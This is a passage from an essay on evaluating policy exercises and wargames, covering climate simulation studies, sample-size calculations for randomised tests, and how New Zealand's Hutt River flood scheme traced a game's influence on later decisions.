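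The wording of a question can change how many people get it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible because those men are included in the first. When students were asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, 25% made this mistake, and only 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The town should therefore ask, "Of 100 towns like ours, how many would have a great flood in the next ten years?"

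Even so, the numbers can mislead. With only seven players, one person's change of mind can shift the average a lot, and players who remember their first answer may stick to it to look consistent. Thinking through scenarios can also make people's estimates worse. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reviews a long study of experts' forecasts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. When Tetlock asked whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the question into many detailed scenarios, they added up to 1.58 on average. Among the "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than others, the total was 2.09. Scaling the numbers back to 1 did not restore the foxes' accuracy, which fell to the level of the weaker forecasters. The facilitator should therefore treat a rise in the estimates as a warning about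 the exercise, not as a better forecast. Climate simulations, for example, can raise players' sense of urgency, which is not an estimate.

An outside reviewer can catch problems the organisers miss. The reviewer should be someone who opposes the sponsor's preferred conclusion, and should read the scenario, options and rules before anyone plays. The town could ask an engineer who dislikes levees. Kofman objected to the Baltic game after RAND had published its results, so his objections could prompt debate but came too late to change the design.

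This check fails if the sponsor picks a friendly reviewer or ignores a hostile one, so the after-action report should print the reviewer's comments in full. Reviewers can be biased too. Lawson would probably find fault with almost any scenario about a cyber catastrophe, so an AI company that invited him should also invite someone who thinks its scenario is too mild.

The last check is a written statement of what the exercise cannot show. It should name the mistake readers are most likely to make, because they have seen general warnings such as "Wargames do not predict" many times and will skip them. For the Baltic game, the statement could be "This game does not show whether Russia would attack, or whether the threat of retaliation would stop it." For the river town, it could be "The bank failed because of a die roll, and the odds were the designer's guess."

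A clear statement that a scenario is hypothetical protects readers better than players. Kitzmann and Mistele report in *The Availability Heuristic* that Carroll's students were fully aware they were imagining a hypothetical event, but imagining it raised their estimates of its likelihood anyway. A councillor who has watched forty houses flood in an exercise can agree with the statement and still vote for the levee because of those houses.

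## Measuring what participants learn

An evaluation of an exercise should distinguish players who understand the problem better from those who have only changed their opinion about it, but most evaluations can't. Trainers often sort evidence about whether training worked into the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model: whether people liked the training (reaction), gained knowledge or skills (learning), act differently at work (behaviour) and improved their organisation's performance (results). Studies of exercises mostly cover reaction and learning, and the largest are about climate change.

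### Climate games

In the role-play World Climate, delegations negotiate emissions cuts and a model calculates the resulting warming. Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed players within a few days before and after 39 sessions held in eight nations between 2015 and 2017. The 2,042 players ranged from middle-school pupils to executives on business courses, and sessions lasted one and a half to three hours. Only 858 players (42%) were new to the game and returned two nearly complete surveys that the researchers could match.

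Rooney-Varga and colleagues put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and reported each change as an effect size:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation of the answers.

By the convention they follow, 0.3 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What the survey covered | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful impacts of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
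| Human activity as the cause | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| How carbon dioxide builds up in the air | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Urgency (worry, anger, fear, guilt) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intent to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The clearest case of learning is the question about the build-up of carbon dioxide, because it has a right answer that most people get wrong. The share of players who got it right rose from a third to a half. Players already scored high on most of the other measures, which left little room for improvement.

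Nobody took both surveys without playing the game, so some of the results are hard to interpret. For urgency, the third of players with the lowest first scores rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while the highest third slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that the game works well for people who start out unconcerned. But survey answers vary from day to day, so a group picked for its low scores includes people who happened to answer low that time. Their next scores tend to be closer to the average even if the game has no effect. A gain of 0.05 for everybody, plus a drift of about 0.05 towards the middle, would produce nearly the same figures. A comparison group would have shown how large the drift was.

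The study's best-known finding is that players whose sense of urgency grew also tended to report a stronger intention to act. Players who became more hopeful did too, to a lesser degree. Gains in knowledge were not significantly linked to intent. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people will act once they have the facts. The finding is only a correlation, and all the answers came from the same two questionnaires, so players who were in a good mood after the game might have rated everything higher. The result is also a little uncomfortable for a sponsor who wants officials to understand a disputed problem, because it suggests that a game can make people keener to act without teaching them much.

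The study has better evidence that the game affects people who don't already agree with its message. About 44% of the players had to attend as part of a course unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of the volunteers. Among American players, those who opposed government regulation of markets began with an urgency score of 0.70, against 0.76 for those who favoured it, and ended at 0.77 against 0.80, which halved the gap. Rooney-Varga and colleagues say the two groups no longer differed significantly, but they used a very strict threshold because they had run 104 tests. The remaining gap would still be significant by the usual 5% standard.

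Later work followed players for longer. *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) studied the Climate Action Simulation, a role-play in which participants use a simulator called En-ROADS to see how policies such as a carbon price affect global temperature. Data from 1,246 participants showed gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted six months, an unusually long follow-up for research on exercises. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) adds that many participants later took climate actions that they attributed to the simulation. However, people can be wrong about why they did something, and those who answered a survey six months later were probably the ones who enjoyed the day most. Climate Interactive helped to build En-ROADS, and its executive director co-wrote the study.

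*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the simulator with the kind of people policy exercises are meant for. MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026) reports that the 949 participants in 37 sessions included state representatives, foreign service officers and executives from energy, finance and technology. Participants tested their own ideas in the simulator with a facilitator's help. Based on surveys before and after the workshop, they gained knowledge of climate solutions, a stronger personal connection to the issue and a greater sense of being able to do something about it. The gains were similar online and in person.

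Only about 32% of these leaders, roughly 300 people, answered both surveys. The others may have been busy, or they may have found the session less useful. Most participants also said that the interactive parts had helped them learn more than conventional, passive methods do. Checking that impression would require a comparison group that sat through a passive version of the session.

Neither World Climate nor the workshops can separate the effect of the model from the effect of arguing with other people about it. In an experiment in Germany, psychologists tried to do this by randomly assigning 249 students of the University of Hagen, a distance-learning university, to four groups. Students in three of the groups each used En-ROADS alone for eight minutes to look for a way to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and each group received a different amount of guidance. The fourth group spent the eight minutes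 studying two screenshots, one of which showed a set of policies that met the target.

Afterwards, the four groups hardly differed in their beliefs about the impacts of climate change, their emotional concern or their motivation to act. But the En-ROADS users felt better able to judge climate policies with tools of this kind, especially those who had explored freely after reading a short explanation of the settings. These results fit the idea that interacting with other participants matters, and so does some limited evidence from elsewhere. MIT Sloan reports that a quarter of the leaders interviewed described their interactions with others as influential. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* attributes changes in students' knowledge and attitudes to group deliberation around the World Climate model.

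The German result is still weak evidence that role-play itself produces the effect, because eight minutes alone and a two-hour negotiation differ in length and guidance as well as in whether students work with others. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an effect like World Climate's. With about 62 students in each group, a comparison of two groups would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about 39% of the time.

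### Security games and emergency exercises

MIT's political-military games of the late 1950s and early 1960s were among the first to be surveyed systematically. In *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) tried to reach all 148 people who had played in the nine games since 1958. Eighty-two took part in the survey, some up to six years after playing. Of these, 57 said they had learned something, most often about how governments plan foreign policy. Almost two-thirds called their involvement extreme or intense, and three-quarters of the 25 people interviewed could still recall at least the purpose of their game and the crisis in it.

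Barringer and Whaley thought "sensitizing" described the games' effect better than "learning." The games mostly made players more alert to things they already knew, and what players took away depended largely on what they brought to the game. This modest claim may be a fair description of what a policy exercise can do. Most officials know that an ally could refuse to help, but seeing one refuse in an exercise may be what makes them plan for it.

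Besides asking for opinions, the survey tested critics' worry that a former player would see a real crisis as a rerun of the game and consider too few options. Barringer and Whaley took 14 situations from the old games and asked respondents which American policy was most likely in each and how it would turn out. People who had played the game in question answered much like everybody else, and Barringer and Whaley concluded that playing does not narrow a person's choices. But the result would have been the same if the games had no lasting effect at all. Picking one answer from a list also doesn't show how many options a person would think of unprompted. On average, only about nine respondents had played each game, so the test could have detected only a large difference.

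A study at the US Naval War College used objective tests and a comparison group to measure what officers learned in a course on operational art, the planning of campaigns. All the seminars in the study covered the 1944 battle of Leyte Gulf as a case study, and some then played it as a wargame called *War at Sea*. The researchers tested students before the topic began, after the case study and, in the seminars that played, after the game. The study found that wargaming increased learning and shifted students' preferences towards learning through games. A companion article, *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr, 2024), covers those preferences. Students did not seem to recognise the value of the debrief.

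Instructors chose whether their seminars would play, so the players may have had teachers who were better at games or more enthusiastic about the material. The players also spent extra time on the battle before their last test. Even so, the study was a clear advance on the college's earlier evidence, a 2019 survey in which more than 95% of students agreed that the wargame was valuable. That survey helped persuade the department to use more wargaming before anybody had measured what students learned from it.

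Lee and Shirkey's *Going Beyond the Existing Consensus* describes a classroom comparison in which students improved by about the same amount between two tests whether or not they took part in a simulation. The two groups improved most on different topics, however. A game may therefore teach different things from a lecture without teaching more overall, and a test that covers only the lecture's topics would not show this difference.

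*Assessing the Benefits of Simulations and War Games* (Schanzer, Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a game called *Acceleration* at Duke University, looking for skills closer to those needed under deep uncertainty. The study covered three runs of the game with 66 students over two semesters. Teams played the United States, Russia, Germany, California and Google. Each week of a seven-week course, they made moves, negotiated and saw the world change in response. The crises ranged from an extremist takeover of a Californian city to a dispute over the waters of the Nile.

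Students became better at seeing a problem from another party's position and at tracing the second- and third-order effects of an action, according to *Why the Homeland Security Workforce Must Learn to "Play Games"*, an HSToday article by Schanzer and Gartenstein-Ross. The evaluators measured both skills objectively but relied on students' own ratings for national security knowledge and teamwork. NCITE's *What are the advantages of simulation-based training for the homeland security enterprise?*, a page from the research centre that supported the work, describes the method as surveys before and after the course, plus focus groups. That method can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of discussing world politics with classmates for seven weeks. Gartenstein-Ross founded the company that made *Acceleration*, and the article recommends the company's newer product.

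Emergency planners run far more exercises than universities do, but they rarely evaluate them this thoroughly. Of the 13 studies of mass-casualty exercises that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, ten measured reactions and ten measured learning, usually with a knowledge test or self-rated confidence. Eight also scored people's performance during the exercise. Only one study, with 83 paramedic students in Thailand, assigned people at random. It was also the only one to retest knowledge, just a week later.

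*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies and found similar weaknesses. Ten evaluated a single exercise, mostly from participants' feedback forms and the organisers' reflections. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria, and many were unclear about the researchers' role. The review sought lessons on designing exercises, so it did not estimate how much people learn. One of the included studies surveyed its participants again one month and six months later.

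### What a higher score means

Most of these studies measure success by whether participants learn an established fact, agree with a message, feel more confident or enjoy themselves. Testing established facts is appropriate when an exercise rehearses a procedure, such as paramedics sorting casualties, because experts agree on the correct answer. A policy exercise about a disputed problem needs other measures, because participants can score higher on the usual ones while understanding the problem less.

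For the questions about climate impacts, for example, participants rated how likely various harms were, such as stronger storms and less clean drinking water, and a higher rating counted as more knowledge. This is reasonable for climate change because the evidence for these harms is strong. But suppose the river town copied the method and asked its councillors how likely a severe flood is. Those who had watched the houses flood would give higher ratings, and the town would record this as learning. A councillor who became less certain after learning that two hydrologists disagree about the storm tracks would lower the town's score.

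Agreement with a model raises a similar problem. MIT Sloan reports that leaders became more accurate at identifying weak climate solutions, such as planting trees and spending more on research into new zero-carbon technologies. The weakness of tree planting follows largely from arithmetic about land and carbon, but how much the research would achieve is much harder to know. Lempert and colleagues used the chance of a cheap technological breakthrough as their example of a probability that no evidence will settle. A leader who adopts the simulator's answer about research has learned what En-ROADS assumes, which is useful but is counted in the survey as knowledge of the world.

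The lesson can depend a lot on the setting. The German students who used En-ROADS rated a breakthrough in zero-carbon energy as more effective, and energy efficiency as less effective, than the screenshot group did. The leaders, by contrast, came to see energy efficiency in buildings as one of the strongest options. The two studies did not ask identical questions, and they made different comparisons. But a survey that scores participants on agreement with "the model" needs to allow for people drawing different conclusions from it.

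Confidence is the riskiest measure. The officials Friedman questioned were already badly overconfident, and if an exercise made such people more confident, an evaluation based on confidence would count that as a success.

The Duke evaluation comes closest to what a sponsor needs, because tracing indirect effects and seeing another party's position are both part of understanding a disputed problem. The measures that Rooney-Varga and colleagues analysed in World Climate don't test whether players know which assumptions experts dispute, even though players can change some of those assumptions on the screen. Adding a question or two about this would take almost no effort.

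### A better test

A regional flood authority could test whether the river town's game teaches officials more than a good briefing would by randomly assigning officials from many towns to one or the other. Both should last the same time, have the same presenter and use the same facts, and the briefing should include both rainfall models and the case for each. A dull briefing, or one that hid the dispute between the models, would make the game look more effective than it is.

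Researchers need to compare the game with simply giving people information, because that works too. *Climate Action Literacy Interventions Increase Commitments to More Effective Mitigation Behaviors* describes an experiment with 3,895 Americans. Some ranked 21 personal climate actions by their effect and then received feedback, some just read the correct information, and some received nothing. Both ranking and reading led to more accurate beliefs and stronger commitments than receiving nothing. Without the reading group, researchers might have attributed the ranking task's whole effect to its interactive form.

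If the authority wants to know whether any absorbing game would have had the same effect, it can add a group that plays an unrelated one. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* reports such an experiment, using a choose-your-own-story game about the climate. About 72% of its players in Britain said they had imagined their future selves, but so did 49% of those who played the placebo game. Without the placebo group, the climate game would have seemed to produce all 72%. Another group could use the river model without role-play for as long as the game lasts, which would fix the main fault of the German experiment.

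The authority then needs measures on which people can't score better just by becoming more worried or more agreeable. Four such measures would cover most purposes of a policy exercise.

| Measure | What participants do | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp of the dispute | Sort twelve statements into settled, disputed and unknown | One point for each match with a key that experts on both sides approved beforehand |
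| Assumptions named | Write down what has to be true for their preferred plan to work | Count only those that would change the plan if they were false |
| Range of futures | Describe the different ways the next twenty years could go | Count how many they mention from a list of distinct futures drawn up beforehand |
| Willingness to revise | Choose a plan, then read two pieces of news, one that undermines it and one that has no bearing on it | One point for reconsidering after the first, minus one for reconsidering after the second |

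Each scoring rule blocks an easy way to score well. A participant who leaves believing everything is uncertain will wrongly call past river levels disputed and lose points. Someone who lists ten versions of the same flood gets credit for one future. Someone who changes plan at every piece of news scores zero for willingness to revise, as does someone who never changes plan.

The test should use a different problem from the one in the game, such as a town preparing for heatwaves. Otherwise, the players will mention the insurer because they remember one from the game, which the briefing group did not play. The people who score the written answers should not know who played. Before starting, the authority should also name one of the four measures as its main one, so that a lucky result on another does not count as a success.

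The briefing might well do better on the first measure, because a speaker can tell people in one sentence that experts disagree about the storm tracks, while players busy negotiating may never notice the disagreement. If the argument for exercises is right, the game should do better on assumptions and on willingness to revise, because players have to rely on a belief and then watch someone challenge it. If it does no better on either, the authority should hold briefings instead, which cost less.

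Everyone should answer again after three and six months, because some effects of a single event fade. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, a climate education programme for young adults increased their participation in collective action, but the increase had disappeared by three months. Understanding may or may not last longer than activism.

Surveying participants before the exercise lets researchers account for their starting points, which makes the comparison more precise. It may also prime participants to notice whatever the survey asks about, a possibility that Rooney-Varga and colleagues could not rule out in their study of World Climate. For example, a question about hidden assumptions is a strong hint to look for some. The authority can test for this effect by giving the first survey to a random half of each group.

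### How many people the test needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Here d is the smallest effect the authority wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). For an effect of 0.3, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people in each group and 350 altogether.

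World Climate achieved an effect of about 0.3, but that figure compares players before and after the session. The advantage over a good briefing will probably be smaller. According to the formula, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 392 people in each group.

The formula also assumes that every participant's answers are independent, which is false for people who played together. If one councillor in a session makes a brilliant point about insurance, all twelve players hear it, and all twelve may write it down. Their answers then contain less information than those of twelve people who played in twelve different sessions. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

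1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people in a session and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between sessions instead of within them. If every session had the same average, ρ would be 0. If everybody in a session gave identical answers, it would be 1, and a session of twelve would count as one person.

| ρ | Multiplier for sessions of 12 | People in each group | Sessions in each group |
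|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 175 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | about 270 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | about 370 | 31 |
| 0.20 | 3.20 | 560 | 47 |

Nobody knows ρ for policy exercises. It is probably higher for a game than for a lecture, because players influence one another. A small pilot can give a rough estimate.

Larger sessions help little. However many people attend, a group of k sessions provides no more information than k / ρ independent participants would. If ρ is 0.10, ten sessions are equivalent to at most 100 independent participants, even with hundreds of people in each session, and the authority needs at least 18 sessions in each group to match 175 independent participants. This is why an experiment with one room for each condition, like CSIS's game about AI and nuclear crises, is so hard to interpret. Any difference between the conditions may only be a difference between the two rooms.

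World Climate's problem was its lack of a comparison group, not its sample size. Its 858 usable surveys came from 39 sessions, an average of 22 in each. If ρ was 0.05, the same correction reduces them to the equivalent of about 420 independent people, and probably somewhat fewer because the sessions varied so much in size. The main gains are far too large to disappear after that correction.

When people stop answering, the number of sessions needed rises again. If 70% of each session of twelve reply after six months and ρ is 0.10, the authority needs 37 sessions in each group. If only 32% reply, as in the study of leaders, it needs 59. But extra sessions cannot make the groups comparable again if bored members of the briefing group stop replying while bored players continue out of loyalty to their team. A short survey and a phone call to those who don't reply would help more than another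 ten sessions. The authority could also promise the briefing group a game after the last survey to give them a reason to stay.

The river town could not run a test of this size, but organisations that hold many exercises could. RAND has already held more sessions of its AGI exercise than the test requires. If it had given a random half of the groups it invited a briefing instead, it would by now have a good idea of what the exercise adds over a briefing. Smaller sponsors could pool their results if they all asked the same questions. Ten towns that each held three games and three briefings would together have 30 of each, close to the 31 of each that a ρ of 0.10 requires.

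## Tracing whether later decisions changed

An exercise changed a decision if the decision-makers would have chosen differently without it. Better survey answers after a session don't show this, and neither does an official's remark that the day was useful. Suppose the river town plays its game in June, and in September the council votes to buy the reserved land outright so that nobody can build there and later object to a higher bank. The game changed that decision only if the council would not have bought the land without it.

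### Why influence is hard to show

An investigator has to infer what the council would have done without the game, and other events between June and September may have affected its decision. The insurer may have written to the town, a storm may have frightened people, or the price of land may have fallen. Causes can also work together, for example if councillors took the insurer's letter seriously only because they had argued with an insurer in the game.

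President Bill Clinton's response to the threat of biological terrorism in 1998 shows how hard it can be to trace a decision to a wargame. Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and asked intelligence experts how credible it was. In March 1998, around the time he was reading the novel, the White House played out a biological attack in a wargame. In April Clinton called a special cabinet meeting, and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) credits the novel, with the game reinforcing it. Dougherty's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* credits the novel with prompting the national stockpile of medical supplies and leaves out the game, and the dates fit both accounts.

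Governments keep many security games secret, and officials who change their minds seldom write down why. The organisers are usually the best-informed witnesses because they were in the room and kept the notes. But they have a reason to see success, and they know much more about their own exercise than about everything else that reached the officials that year. Players can also mislead, because it is easier to credit a memorable game than a dull memo that influenced them more.

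Finding a game mentioned in an official paper can be much stronger evidence about its influence than finding no mention. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a game did or did not change a decision. If it did, there might be only a 30% chance that the official paper mentions the game, because officials tend to justify decisions by cost and law. If it did not, the chance might be 2%. On those guesses, finding a mention raises the probability of influence from 50% to about 94%, while finding none lowers it only to about 42%. Dates can be more decisive, because a game cannot have caused a decision that came before it.

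### The Hutt River scheme

The best-documented success comes from Lower Hutt, a New Zealand city on a floodplain near Wellington. In 2001 the regional council, Greater Wellington, began upgrading the river's defences to withstand a flood that occurs, on average, once in 440 years. If the odds stayed constant, the chance of at least one such flood in a century would be about 20%. If climate change made the same flood a once-in-100-years event, the chance would rise to 63%.

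By 2011 the council had to plan the stretch through the city centre, and its staff asked the climate change institute at Victoria University of Wellington to help them find out whether the 1-in-440 standard would hold for another hundred years. Researchers there combined 12 climate models with four scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, which gave 48 possible climates with no agreed probabilities. They then used a river model to estimate flood frequencies for each climate.

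Judy Lawrence of the institute worked with Marjolijn Haasnoot of Deltares, a Dutch research institute that had helped develop dynamic adaptive policy pathways. A planner using this method maps out sequences of measures, marks when each would stop meeting the objective, and shows which later measures would still be available. They used the Sustainable Delta Game, a Dutch game that combines a board, cards and a computer model, to introduce the method. Victoria University of Wellington's *Game changer* describes how Lawrence's project, partly funded by the regional council, adapted the game with New Zealand rainfall, drought and sea-level scenarios.

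*Games and knowledge broking to change decision behaviour* (Lawrence, 2017) describes how the game is played. Teams develop a plan for a river or coast that copes with floods, water use, the environment and social change over the next 100 years. In each of four rounds, each team settles its aims, chooses at most two policy cards and considers what local communities and campaign groups want. The teams then negotiate and agree on two actions for everybody. A model on a laptop simulates the following years and shows how well those actions met the aims, and the teams adjust their plans. In a later online game based on it, TU Delft's *Adaptive Planning Game*, players advise the mayor of an invented port town that can afford to make investment decisions only every 20 years.

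In the debrief, the facilitator asks whether the teams reacted to events or planned ahead, when they changed strategy, and what arguments changed their minds. One group admitted that it "took the low cost options to see what happened". Another found that cooperating with people upstream cost little and worked well. Lawrence reports that players considered more options than usual and learned that large works need years of preparation. These accounts come from an organiser's summary slides, which don't show how many players learned each lesson.

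The game was one part of a longer effort. Lawrence and Haasnoot describe four phases over four years: framing the science to create interest, using the game to raise awareness, experimenting with the pathways method, and applying it. Council staff organised further workshops themselves, and the method then went to elected councillors.

Meanwhile, officers from the regional council, the city council and the national transport agency had drawn up ten designs for the narrowest stretch. *Hutt River City Centre Upgrade Project* (Atapattu, 2015), a paper for the regional council, describes how they judged the designs, first against a list of criteria, then on value for money, and finally with adaptive pathways. The three designs below matter most. A berm is the strip of ground between the river channel and the flood bank.

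| Design | Channel width | Minimum berm | Meets 1-in-440 standard until | Rank on criteria | Rank on value for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 90 m | 50 m | 2100 or later | 1 | 7 |
| 2C | 90 m | 25 m | About 2100 | 3 | 1 |
| 4A | 70 m | 15 m | About 2045 | 7 | 3 |

Analysts combined the main design types into six feasible pathways, such as starting with the narrow channel and widening it later. They tested the pathways against different climates, discount rates, building costs and flood losses. Because nobody could supply agreed probabilities, they also calculated how probable a given climate would have to be for one pathway to be better than another, much as the river town could with its three options.

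The council put two pathways to the public. Option A was to build 2C straight away, and Option B was to build 4A first and start widening it to 2C in about 2035. In a second paper that December, Atapattu (2015) reported that 74% of the 279 respondents preferred Option A and 15% preferred Option B. Of the 43 owners of affected property who replied, 28 preferred A and 13 preferred B (Greig, 2015, *Report of the Hutt River City Centre Upgrade Project Hearing Panel*). The council chose Option A.

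Many owners wanted certainty. Under Option B, they could have waited years for the council to buy their land, and a later council might have had other priorities. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024), a worldwide review, reports that citizens wanted the larger change at once because the money was available and might not be later. The invented river town's staged plan has the same weakness. On the Hutt, residents raised the problem during an ordinary public consultation, without playing a game.

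The cost comparison was less clear. Option A would cost NZ$143 million, and Option B NZ$114 million followed by NZ$68 million. If the council paid for A or for the first step of B today, and for B's second step in 20 years, B would be cheaper at any discount rate above about 4.4% a year. In June, Atapattu reported that pathways with later steps could be more economical on average, but in December officers estimated that B would be more expensive in most cases, even after discounting. A 2015 economic study, put online by Greater Wellington Regional Council (2022), found that most sensitivity tests favoured starting with the narrow channel. The council chose Option A, the one-step plan, although part of its own analysis favoured the staged one.

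### What the game contributed

Of the decisions the game might have changed, the final choice of Option A is the least likely. Design 2C ranked first on value for money before the pathways step, and the public strongly supported building it at once. The council might well have chosen it without the game or the pathways method.

There is a stronger case that the game influenced an earlier change of direction. In 2001 the council expected to keep the works inside the existing river corridor. By 2015 its officers had told it that any such design would fall below the standard by about 2045, and they recommended a wider river that required all or part of 118 properties. However, the forecast for 2045 came from the climate and flood analysis, which the council could have used without a game.

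Lawrence and Haasnoot trace the adoption of the method, and the evidence is strongest for this change. The council used pathways as a formal step in its evaluation, and staff later used them for other rivers. Lawrence and Haasnoot acknowledge that the game was not the only cause. Lawrence also acted as a knowledge broker, a trusted go-between who brings new methods to officials and helps them with the details. Storms and new scientific reports had drawn attention to the risk, and since 2004 the law had required councils to consider the effects of climate change.

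The council's documents contain more direct evidence for the rival causes than for the game. In the June paper, Atapattu explained the pathways step and said that new climate projections were on their way, but didn't mention the game. Greig's panel justified the design standard with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and with national guidelines that councils should allow for heavier rain. As the arithmetic above suggests, a missing mention is only weak evidence against influence, since few officials would cite a game in a paper about flood banks. The order of events matters more, because the council asked for help with uncertainty before its staff played. The game therefore cannot have created that interest, though it may have sustained it.

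The evaluators, Lawrence and Haasnoot, also ran the intervention. Lawrence led the New Zealand version of the game, and Haasnoot had helped create the game and the planning method. No outsider would have followed the council so closely for four years, but their involvement made it hard for them to conclude that the game made little difference. The best sign that it mattered is that the council helped pay for its development, which is more convincing than praise on a feedback form. Separating the game's effect from the go-between's would require comparing councils that had both with councils that had only the go-between.

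The method spread quickly. New Zealand's national guidance on coastal hazards made adaptive pathways central in 2017, and councils in Hawke's Bay used the game while planning for their coast. Lawrence co-edited the national guidance, so its use of the method is evidence of how influential a well-connected researcher can be rather than independent evidence of the game's value.

### Ten years of pathways

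Planners can adopt a method without carrying out the plans they make with it. *A Decade of Dynamic Adaptive Decision-making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Lawrence, April 2023) describes a meeting where researchers and practitioners reviewed ten years of using these tools. They had applied them to coasts, rivers, roads, water supply and conservation, but few projects had reached implementation. Lawrence attributes this to obstacles in governance and funding, and participants called for local and national government to share responsibility.

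Haasnoot and colleagues found the same pattern worldwide. Of the 238 papers they studied in depth, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of those involved stakeholders. Few pathways have been fully implemented. Officials must use planning rules that assume a fixed plan, and decision-makers are reluctant to leave developers uncertain. Developers want early profits, and elections come every few years. In the United States, courts have rejected adaptive water plans for not being specific enough about how agencies would meet their legal duties. In one project, people who had come to understand the uncertainty better used it to justify a fixed solution.

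Haasnoot and colleagues report that the method gave decision-makers more confidence and helped them notice choices that would be hard to reverse. They also say that games have been useful in preparing people to design pathways, but the evidence they cite is Lawrence and Haasnoot's study of the Hutt, and Lawrence is also one of the review's four authors. The review and the study are therefore not separate confirmations, because they rest on the same evidence.

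The Hutt scheme is going ahead as part of a wider programme, which Hutt City Council's *Building futures through Te Wai Takamori o Te Awa Kairangi* (2025) puts at NZ$1.5 billion and expects to run until 2031. But the council's money is less certain than owners hoped when they chose Option A. Greater Wellington's *Cost updated for Te Awa Kairangi / Hutt River flood protection; co-funding discussed* (2026) estimates that the flood works will now cost NZ$535.4 million, about NZ$185 million more than budgeted. Part of the rise comes from inflation, changes to the bridge, extra land and moving a sewer. Councillors will receive funding options in mid-2027. Building in one step made the scheme less dependent on later councils, but it still depends on them. A game about the Hutt today would need a player for the national government, because the council is asking it to share the cost.

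### What politicians said after a climate simulation

Researchers can sometimes count what officials do in public, which is more objective than asking them whether a workshop influenced them. Members of MIT's Climate Pathways Project, which runs workshops for politicians with the En-ROADS climate simulator, did this with tweets. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compares 140 policymakers who had used the simulator with 447 who had not. The researchers collected 1,678,502 tweets, nearly 2,900 per person. They used word lists and trained classifiers to identify tweets about the urgency and scale of climate change, and tweets about the policies that matter most in the simulator.

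Politicians who took part in a climate workshop posted significantly more tweets of both kinds. This may partly reflect who chose to attend, since those politicians tended to tweet more about climate change anyway. Republicans tweeted about it significantly less than others.

The researchers dealt with part of this problem by controlling for each politician and each month. Suppose, with invented figures, that climate tweets rose from 4% to 7% of participants' total, and from 2% to 3% of everyone else's because of a heatwave. Participants already tweeted more about climate, so comparing 7% with 3% would exaggerate the effect. Subtracting the others' 1-point rise from the participants' 3-point rise leaves a difference of 2 points. The controls work in a similar way, and the rise in tweets about urgency and scale remained after they were applied. The researchers do not report the same check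 for tweets about particular policies.

The controls remove fixed differences between politicians, but not a change in a politician's interest just before the workshop. A senator who joins the energy committee in March may accept an invitation in April and tweet more about the climate from May, even if the workshop had no effect. The organisers could test this by inviting politicians in random order and comparing those who had attended with those still waiting.

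A politician can also tweet about the urgency of climate change without voting any differently. *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?*, an earlier paper from the same project, describes a plan to examine legislative work as well as statements for a year before and a year after each workshop. More than 120 members of Congress had taken part by then. A change in the bills they sponsored would be much closer to a changed decision than a change in their tweets.

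### Wars that people had played beforehand

The US Navy's games between the world wars have the best reputation of any military wargames. Perla and McGrady call them a prime example of success. Appleget, Kline and Wirtz (2018), in *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?*, explain that the Naval War College helped write the early plans for a war with Japan, and that generations of officers learned the distances, supply problems and islands of the Pacific by playing the games there. Admiral Nimitz, a graduate of the college, later followed a strategy in the central Pacific much like those in the games.

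A resemblance between the games and the war does not show that one caused the other. Several planning staffs worked on the war plan for more than thirty years, and some routes across the Pacific are obvious from a map. Nimitz's remark that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise gave the college too much credit, since Pearl Harbor was also a surprise. The games probably had their greatest effect on what officers knew when they took command, which is valuable but hard to tie to any one order.

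One of the clearest ignored warnings also concerned Pearl Harbor. In February 1932, during a large exercise with real ships and aircraft, Admiral Harry Yarnell approached Hawaii from the north through bad weather, without lights or radio. On a Sunday, he launched 152 planes that "attacked" airfields, depots and ships at anchor. Officers argued about the result, and the defenders of 1941 made little use of it. Japanese observers had watched the exercise, and Appleget and colleagues write that historians credit the observers' reports with influencing a 1936 Japanese study that recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor.

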